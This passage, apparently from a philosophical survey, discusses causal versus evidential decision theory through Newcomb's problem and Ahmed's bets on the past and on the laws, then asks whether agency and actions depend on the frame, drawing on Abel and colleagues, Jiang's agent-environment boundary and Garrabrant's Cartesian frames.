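To explain why the predictions are so accurate, the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed that an unknown common cause influences both the prediction and the decision situation, which then causes the movement. Once the player knows what decision situation she is in, she learns nothing more about the common cause from her movement, so Eells concluded that she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests instead that the decision situation is itself the common cause, with one arrow leading from it to the movement and another to the prediction. In this model, deciding on one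 box causes the predictor to expect it, so the player should decide on one box.

Spohn rejects evidential decision theory even though every arrow in this graph runs forward in time. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he thinks that someone who wants to smoke should smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks she should neither want to smoke nor smoke.

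To reconcile his graph with his principle that actions have no causes in the agent's own model, Spohn removes the decision situation, which leaves only the movement, the prediction and the money. When a modeller removes a common cause, she normally adds an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one. Here the arrow would run from the prediction to the movement, and his principle would require him to delete it, so the player should take both boxes. Spohn instead draws the arrow from the movement to the prediction. He says it doesn't represent backwards causation and only records that the two had a common cause in the decision. He draws it this way because the arrow would have survived if the prediction had come after the movement, and he thinks the timing shouldn't matter.

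Spohn's argument is most convincing in the earlier case of the person who gets money for deciding now to drink a toxin later. If a brain scanner checks for her intention, an early decision affects the scanner's reading and also causes her to drink, so Spohn thinks she should decide to drink, refuse to reconsider, and then drink.

However, the player in Newcomb's problem may not hear about the boxes until after the prediction is made. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along without having thought about it, just as most people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about that. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. It does seem weak as advice, because a player who was already committed will take one box anyway, and if she is still undecided when she reaches the boxes, her decision comes too late to have caused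 the prediction.

The timing of the action variable matters more than whether it is a mental event. If options are decisions, as Hedden thinks, and the player in Newcomb's problem makes her decision in front of the boxes, causal decision theory still recommends taking both.

### Betting on the past

In some cases, no earlier variable could serve as the agent's action. Arif Ahmed describes one in *Causal Decision Theory is False* (first circulated in 2010). Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P. P is roughly the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, determines that Suzie will now take Bet 2. Suzie is certain that determinism is true.

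| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But nothing she does now affects the distant past, so the causal formula uses the same credence in P for both bets. If that credence is p, the bets are worth

Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

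Bet 1 is better by 9 whatever p is, so causal decision theory recommends a bet Suzie is certain to lose. Ahmed says that everyone he has asked prefers Bet 2. Treating Suzie's circuitry as the action wouldn't change the recommendation, because her circuitry doesn't affect the distant past either.

A defender of Menzies and Price's agency theory could say that P depends causally on Suzie's bet, because the two remain correlated even if she chooses freely. Causal decision theory would then recommend Bet 2. Ahmed replies that, on this view, every human action would influence the past events that determined it, and he doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation.

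### Betting on the laws

Ahmed (2013) describes a related problem in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample*. Suppose someone asks Suzie whether L, a deterministic theory of physics, is true. She is 90% confident that it is, and she cares only about giving a true answer. It seems obvious that she should say yes.

But on the standard theory of counterfactuals, a different answer would have meant a small violation of the laws, so L would have been false. Schwarz's blog post *Decision-making under determinism* describes a version in which the agent answers by raising or lowering an arm. There are three possibilities, assuming that if L is actually false, it would still be false if the agent answered differently.

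| What is actually the case | If she said yes, her answer would be | If she said no, her answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she says yes | true | true |
| L is true and she says no | false | false |
| L is false | false | true |

Saying no is never worse, and it is better if L is false. Causal decision theory therefore recommends saying no unless she is completely certain of L.

Elga (2021) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that a better theory of counterfactuals would not be enough. Suppose Suzie raises her hand to say yes and keeps it down to say no. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that she raises her hand. In a second problem, she gets a large prize if H is true and a small bonus if she keeps her hand down. She can't affect H, so a causal decision theorist should want her to take the bonus,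 just as the player should take both boxes.

Elga's result covers every theory that ranks an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. No such theory can always recommend both saying yes in the first problem and taking the bonus in the second. The proof has four main steps:

1. If she should take the bonus however large the prize is, H must be at least as probable on the supposition that she keeps her hand down as on the supposition that she raises it.
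2. If she raises her hand and L is true, H is true. On the supposition that she raises it, H is therefore at least as probable as L.
3. If she keeps her hand down and L is true, H is false. On that supposition, L is therefore at least as likely to be false as H is to be true.
4. It follows that saying no is at least as likely to give a true answer as saying yes, so the theory can't require her to say yes.

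### Kment's weighted average

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment agrees with Ahmed that Suzie should take Bet 2, but thinks some Newcomb players should still take both boxes. In Kment's view, an agent should hold fixed every fact her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws of nature. She should also evaluate each option assuming that it is open, meaning compatible with those facts.

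Let D be the hypothesis that the facts her decision doesn't affect determine whether she takes option A. Kment derives the rule

U(A) = Cr(D | A is open) · EUₑ(A | D) + Cr(not D | A is open) · EU꜀(A | not D)

where EUₑ and EU꜀ are the evidential and causal expected utilities. An option's value is therefore a weighted average of its evidential and causal assessments. Suzie is certain of D, so only the evidential assessment counts. Bet 2 is worth $1 and Bet 1 is worth −$1.

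In Newcomb's problem, the advice depends on how likely the player thinks it is that the past and the laws of nature determine her choice. Suppose she thinks the probability is one half. If they do determine it, she thinks they are equally likely to make her take one box or both. If they don't, she thinks there is an even chance that the million is in the opaque box.

To evaluate taking one box, she sets aside the possibility that the facts determine that she takes both, which had credence 1/4. The remaining possibilities are that the facts determine that she takes one box, with credence 1/4, and that they don't determine her choice, with credence 1/2. Dividing each by their total of 3/4 gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Similar reasoning gives the same weights for taking both boxes.

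One box: 1/3 × $990,000 + 2/3 × $500,000 ≈ $663,000

Both boxes: 1/3 × $11,000 + 2/3 × $501,000 ≈ $338,000

She should therefore take one box. With these figures, even a credence of about 0.2% that her choice is determined would be enough, because taking one box is better by $979,000 if her choice is determined and worse by only $1,000 if it isn't.

One objection is that this rule gives too much weight to a tiny difference in belief. If the player is certain that the past and the laws make her choice 99.99% probable without determining it, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that her credence that the million is there, on the assumption that an option is open, jumps too, so we should expect the values to jump. This explains the jump,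 but it won't persuade someone who doubts that she should make that assumption.

One of Ahmed's other bets adds to the difficulty. Suppose the laws are not deterministic, and the probability of some claim Q about the past is 20% given that Suzie takes Bet 1 and 80% given that she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. On average, people who take Bet 1 lose 20 cents and people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents. Causal decision theory still recommends Bet 1, because it is $2 better whether or not Q is true. Kment's rule also recommends Bet 1, because it gives the same advice as causal decision theory when nothing determines the choice.

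The rule can also recommend denying a theory that the agent thinks is probably true. Suppose she is 60% confident that L is true and determines that she will deny it, 10% confident that L is true and determines that she will affirm it, and 30% confident that L is false and her answer is not determined. Affirming L is open only in the last two cases, and given those cases the probability that L is true is 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4. Denying L is open only in the first and last cases, and given those cases the probability that L is false is 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3. Under the rule, she should therefore deny L, although she is 70% confident that it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it is surprising because the theory seemed to explain why people should bet on what they believe.

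### Replies from causal decision theorists

James Joyce responds to a version of the bet on the past in which the agent is highly confident of determinism. According to Kment, Joyce argues that the agent isn't really facing a choice if determinism is true, so she should assume it is false when evaluating her options, and take Bet 1. Elga describes Joyce's view as more nuanced, and reads him as denying that the case is a genuine Newcomb problem.

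Kment objects that the past could determine an action by determining that someone makes a genuine decision to perform it. Joyce's reasoning also seems to lead to bad advice about bets on determinism. Suppose betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. Someone who was nearly certain of determinism, but considered only the possibility that it was false, would bet against it to win $1.

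Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren blame the standard theory of counterfactuals for the problem about laws. One of their solutions, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, allows impossible worlds, in which the agent answers differently even though the past and the deterministic laws are the same. For the bet on the past, they ignore outcomes that the agent is certain would break the laws. Kment objects that they need two separate repairs for what looks like a single problem.

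Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, questions the assumption in Elga's proof that a causal decision theorist must handle both problems by supposing each option from the same starting credences. Fusco treats the laws as predictors of the agent's choice and relies on the fact that an option's value in causal decision theory can depend on what the agent expects to decide.

### Whether the advice is evidence for a definition

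Denying that Suzie has a choice protects causal decision theory from the counterexample, but anyone can protect a rule for evaluating options by denying that the awkward cases contain any options. We therefore need another reason to accept the reply's definition of choice. Because that definition excludes determined behaviour, it also has the implausible consequence that nobody has ever chosen what to have for lunch if determinism is true. Ahmed adds that, under this definition, any evidence for determinism would be evidence that causal decision theory doesn't apply to people like us.

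Advice that the agent can't use can count against a definition of action. "Have the egg be good" is useless to Savage's cook, and we can see this without a theory of rationality. Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for or against a definition because people disagree about what the advice should be. People who take one box point out that they usually leave with a million dollars. People who take both reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, an answer that Spohn now finds self-pitying. Someone who counts the player's circuitry as the action because doing so leads to the million has already assumed that the player should take one box, so she can't use that definition to argue for taking one box.

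Suzie's bet is better evidence about decision theory because people mostly agree about what she should do. But it doesn't help us decide which variable to mark as the action, because causal and evidential decision theorists both mark her choice of bet. They disagree about what to hold fixed when evaluating that choice.

A programmer designing an agent can reasonably make it search over whichever variable leads to the best results. Salamon treats the three models as designs and asks when each would be useful. But a person in front of the boxes needs to know which variables her choice can determine.

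It may help to use a test that doesn't mention advice and ask, as in the edge test, whether a variable would change if its effects changed. Suppose we mark the gene that causes smoking and cancer as the action. The recommendation would be to lack the gene, and a woman who doesn't smoke probably does lack it, just as a player who takes one box probably has the circuitry for it. But the woman's genes would be the same even if this one were harmless. The player's circuitry, however, may have adapted to how the predictor pays if she has played many times and it scans her again before each game. That is a reason to mark the circuitry as the action, and it doesn't depend on wanting the million. If the predictor scanned her only once, before she had heard of any such game, her circuitry had no chance to adapt, so that reason no longer applies.

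## Whether the answer depends on how the system is described

We could use the edge test to find out whether the player's circuitry adapts to how the predictor pays, but only after we choose the variables and decide how long to give the system to adapt. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables, which they call a frame. Miao similarly calls a variable exogenous only relative to a model. If every definition of action needs choices like these, perhaps a variable is an action only under a given description of the system.

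### Four conditions and a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue for a conclusion like this about agency in general, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They take most of their account from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), whose paper *Defining Agency* comes from cognitive science. In Abel and colleagues' version, a system has agency if

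1. it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings,
2. it is the source of its own actions,
3. it has a goal, and
4. it adapts what it does to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

They argue that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a commitment that the system itself does not determine. A reference frame is a set of four such commitments, one for each condition.

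For example, a thermostat's output is an electrical signal if we draw its boundary around the sensor and the switch, but warm air if we include the heater. Abel and colleagues mention a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.

Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include. In a model that contains only the room's temperature and the switch, the switch depends only on the temperature outside the device. If we add the target temperature stored in the thermostat, the switch also depends on something inside the device. If we then add the owner who set the target, the source seems to be the owner.

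The goal is even less certain. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the room to 20°" perfectly. Indifference fits anything a system does, because a system that valued every outcome equally would have no reason to prefer one behaviour to another. To rule out goals like these, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

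As for adaptation, the thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, and it doesn't if only a change in its rule counts.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a rigorous definition of a reference frame to later work. They establish that we have to make several choices before we can call a thermostat an agent. They also make the stronger claim that these choices are arbitrary, but their support for it is uneven.

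A system can have one particular goal even if its behaviour fits many, just as a patient can have one particular infection even if another would cause the same cough. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour leaves the goal open only when nobody intervenes. An experimenter could replace the heater with a weaker one, so that the broken thermostat's usual signal warms the room to only 15°. If the signal stayed the same, we would have good evidence that 20° was not the thermostat's goal.

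"Adaptation" can refer to two different properties. The thermostat's output varies with the temperature, but its rule does not vary with the heater. Both statements are true whichever frame we prefer, so we only have to decide which property "agency" refers to. Ohmura and colleagues likewise note that judgements of agency may vary with how much the observer expects of an agent. They distinguish systems that pursue a goal, systems that switch between goals and systems that generate new ones, and add a fourth level that people usually assume in debates about morality and free will. People who have different levels in mind may disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent even if they agree about what it does.

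Abel and colleagues expect agency to be frame-dependent however we define it. Their best case for this is the boundary, because moving it changes the system's inputs and outputs. One might object that moving the boundary just picks out a different system, since a thermostat is not the same system as a thermostat with its heater. Abel and colleagues recognise that the boundary may seem special in this way, and reply that their argument rests on all four conditions.

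### The boundary and the best policy

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that several quantities theorists use to analyse a program can depend on where we draw the boundary between the program and its environment. For example, programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. Counting the shrinking as part of the game instead of part of the program doesn't affect what the program does, but it can change the optimal policy.

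A simplified version of one of Jiang's examples shows how. A robot goes through a left or a right door, then faces a light that is red or green. It wins a point by pressing the button of the same colour. The light is red 90% of the time behind the left door and 50% of the time behind the right one. The two colours look identical on the robot's black-and-white camera.

If the camera is part of the environment, the agent receives the same grey picture every time. Its best policy is to go left and press the red button, which wins 0.9 points on average, while going right wins 0.5. If the camera is part of the agent, the environment supplies a coloured light, and the best policy for that environment is to press the matching button, which always wins a point. Both doors are then equally good. Jiang concludes that someone who trained a robot by showing it the second policy might teach it nothing,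 because a player who sees colours has no reason to go left.

We can take this further and count every future random event as part of the environment's present state. Then nothing is random, and the optimal policy is the one for a player who knows how every coin will land. Under that policy, Savage's cook breaks the egg into the bowl if it is good and throws it away if it is rotten.

But a robot with a black-and-white camera can't carry out any policy that depends on colour. If we compare only the policies that the whole device can carry out, then wherever we draw the boundary, the advice is to go left and press red. Jiang's own solution is similar, and describes states only through the functions that the program can represent, which makes the analysis independent of the boundary. The boundary doesn't affect the average reward from a fixed policy either. In this example, it also doesn't affect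 which variables are actions, since the robot chooses a door and a button in both descriptions.

### Cartesian frames

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed a formalism in which changing the frame can also change what the agent chooses. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents it to philosophers. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world a · e to each pair of options.

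In a talk with the same title, Garrabrant (2020) uses the example of someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

Let S be a set of worlds, such as those in which she has an umbrella. The agent can ensure S if

there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, a · e is in S.

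In the table, the agent can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S, and she can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside it. She controls S if she can do both. The person in the example controls whether she has an umbrella, because she has one in every world in the top row and in none in the bottom row. She can't ensure rain, because each row contains a sunny world.

If we exchange the rows and columns of the frame, "rain" and "sun" become the agent's options, and carrying an umbrella becomes one of the environment's. The four worlds are the same, and each still results from the same pair of options. But the agent can now ensure rain and can no longer ensure that anyone has an umbrella. In a third frame, the agent has all four combinations as options and the environment has only one option, so the agent can ensure any world in the table.

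Nobody would seriously treat the weather as the agent, but some other ways to draw the agent's boundary are more plausible. Suppose a woman has an umbrella outside only if her butler puts it by the door and she picks it up.

| | Butler puts it by the door | Butler leaves it upstairs |
|---|---|---|
| She picks up what is there | umbrella | no umbrella |
| She picks up nothing | no umbrella | no umbrella |

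The woman can ensure that she has no umbrella, but not that she has one. If we treat the household as the agent, the butler's options move from the environment to the agent, and the household can ensure either result. Garrabrant and colleagues call this internalizing. They call the reverse, moving some of an agent's choices into the environment, externalizing. They apply the same idea to a company, which we can treat as one agent or as several departments.

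The definition of "ensure" is useful for a reductive account because it replaces "can" with "there is an option such that, whatever the environment does". But the definition needs a set of options A, and formally A can be any set. Garrabrant and colleagues say their most basic assumption is that an agent can freely choose from a set of available actions, and they connect this assumption with Jeffrey's definition of an act. Their theory describes how options change when we redraw a frame, but it gives no rule for choosing the frame.

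But some of their results hold in every frame. Garrabrant calls a fact observable if, for any two of the agent's options, the agent also has an option that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. If the environment has at least one option, no agent can both observe and control the same fact. If the woman could do both with "I have an umbrella", one of her options would be to have no umbrella if she has one and to have one if she doesn't, a contradiction. This result is close to Price's rule that whatever a deliberator could find out before choosing must be a fixture.

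We can also translate claims about what an agent can ensure from one level of description to another. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, someone chooses whether to ask for chocolate and ends up with an apple, an orange or some chocolate. A coarser description records only how much she enjoys the snack, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. By not asking for chocolate, she can ensure that she gets fruit in the detailed description and an enjoyment of 2 in the coarse one. These claims are equivalent because her enjoyment is 2 in exactly the worlds where she gets fruit. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that tools like this will help with Savage's problem of small worlds, which is that the best act in a simple description may not be the best in a more detailed one.

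### Velocity

A realist about actions can hold that the facts about them are relative to a frame but not arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h, her speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both speeds are objective, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. In both frames, she is moving 5 km/h faster than the seated passengers.

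The comparison with velocity weakens the step from "relative to a frame" to "arbitrary", but we understand velocity so well because physicists can say exactly what a frame is and how to convert between frames. Cartesian frames partly provide this for options, but nothing comparable exists yet for goals or for being the source of an action. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) tries to meet this standard with a formal definition of an agent. The modeller must state what counts as outside the system, which large-scale features count as objects, how far ahead to look, and what policy maintains the object. The paper treats these choices as part of specifying the level of description and compares systems only when the choices match. It therefore denies that the answer's dependence on the description is an arbitrary effect of the observer.

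Another difference between velocity and agency may help the realist. The train is as good a reference frame as the ground, but some ways of dividing the world into agent and environment lead to bad predictions. Suppose we describe the weather as an agent that makes it rain so that people will carry umbrellas. We should then expect the weather to change if people stopped carrying umbrellas in the rain. The weather wouldn't change, but the woman would soon leave her umbrella at home if it stopped keeping her dry.

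### Boundaries that systems make for themselves

To argue from this that there are facts about actions, the realist needs a rule for selecting frames that doesn't mention agents, since mentioning them would make the rule circular. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to define its own identity as an individual, not just to have a boundary. This requirement could serve as the rule, but Abel and colleagues left it out when they adapted the four conditions. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. A living cell makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and would do so even if nobody were observing it.

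Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that boundaries drawn by observers lead to a regress. If a system is an individual only because an observer says so, the observer must be an individual too, which requires a second observer, and so on. A defender of frame-dependence can reply that an observer doesn't have to create the frame, just as the passenger has a speed relative to the train even if nobody measures it.

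Even without the regress, self-maintenance is a promising rule because a biologist can check whether a system produces its own boundary without knowing what an action is. *A Matter of Time* (2026) turns the idea into a research programme that observations could refute. It separates four conditions that many theories conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures it depends on, and goal-directed if it maintains itself in ways that favour its survival. It has agency if it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation, and it is open-ended if it can rebuild the standards and means by which it survives.

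Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, goes further and argues that self-maintaining systems have their own form of causation. A whispered word carries about 10⁻⁹ joules of energy and can set millions of people travelling to another country, while pushing them there would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. Barandiaran's case depends more on how living things maintain and organise themselves than on this difference in energy, which can't distinguish agents because a small noise can also set off an avalanche.

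However, self-maintenance is a better test for organisms than for their actions. A cell that pumps ions through its membrane uses its own energy to regulate what passes in and out. If that makes the pumping an action, sweating looks like an action too. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that energy is the wrong measure, because a gliding bird acts even though the wind supplies most of the energy. They require the agent as a whole, rather than some module inside it, to drive its activity. This may exclude sweating, but it brings back Frankfurt's problem of saying when a mechanism in a person's body counts as the person.

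The rule also seems to exclude a chess program that compares its moves and plays the best one, because the program doesn't maintain the computer it runs on. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things, but they say people usually call robots agents only because their parts hold together and they do something useful. Someone who thinks the program has options will need another way to select its frame.

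### Choosing frames by prediction

Abel and colleagues suggest that one could turn Dennett's intentional stance into a rule for choosing the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power, but leave this for later research. Usefulness would be a poor criterion because a description has to be useful to someone. Predictive power is better, since we can score descriptions for accuracy and simplicity, much as Orseau and colleagues do, without mentioning an agent.

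If two frames predicted equally well but disagreed about whether a variable was an action, that would be strong evidence that there was no further fact. A thermostat doesn't adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but the thermostat together with its designers does. These statements are compatible because they describe different systems over different periods. They seem to conflict if we leave out the system and the period, just as two speeds for a passenger can seem to conflict if we don't say which is relative to the train. A realist can therefore say that whether a variable is an action is a matter of fact once we specify the system and the period.

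We still have to specify the system and the period. The obvious choice in the cook's case seems to be the cook himself and a period that ends when he must do something with the egg, but we make that choice by asking who is deciding and by when, so it can't be part of a reductive definition. An observer who starts with unlabelled variables could try many boundaries and periods and keep those that predict best, but she might find several good boundaries, such as those around the woman, the butler and the household.

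Prediction is even less help in Newcomb's problem. Whether we mark the player's algorithm, circuitry or movement as her action, the graph containing all three gives the same probabilities for what she will do and how much she will win. It also gives the same predictions about what would happen if someone intervened on any of them. We therefore can't choose between the three frames by their predictions, although they lead to different advice.
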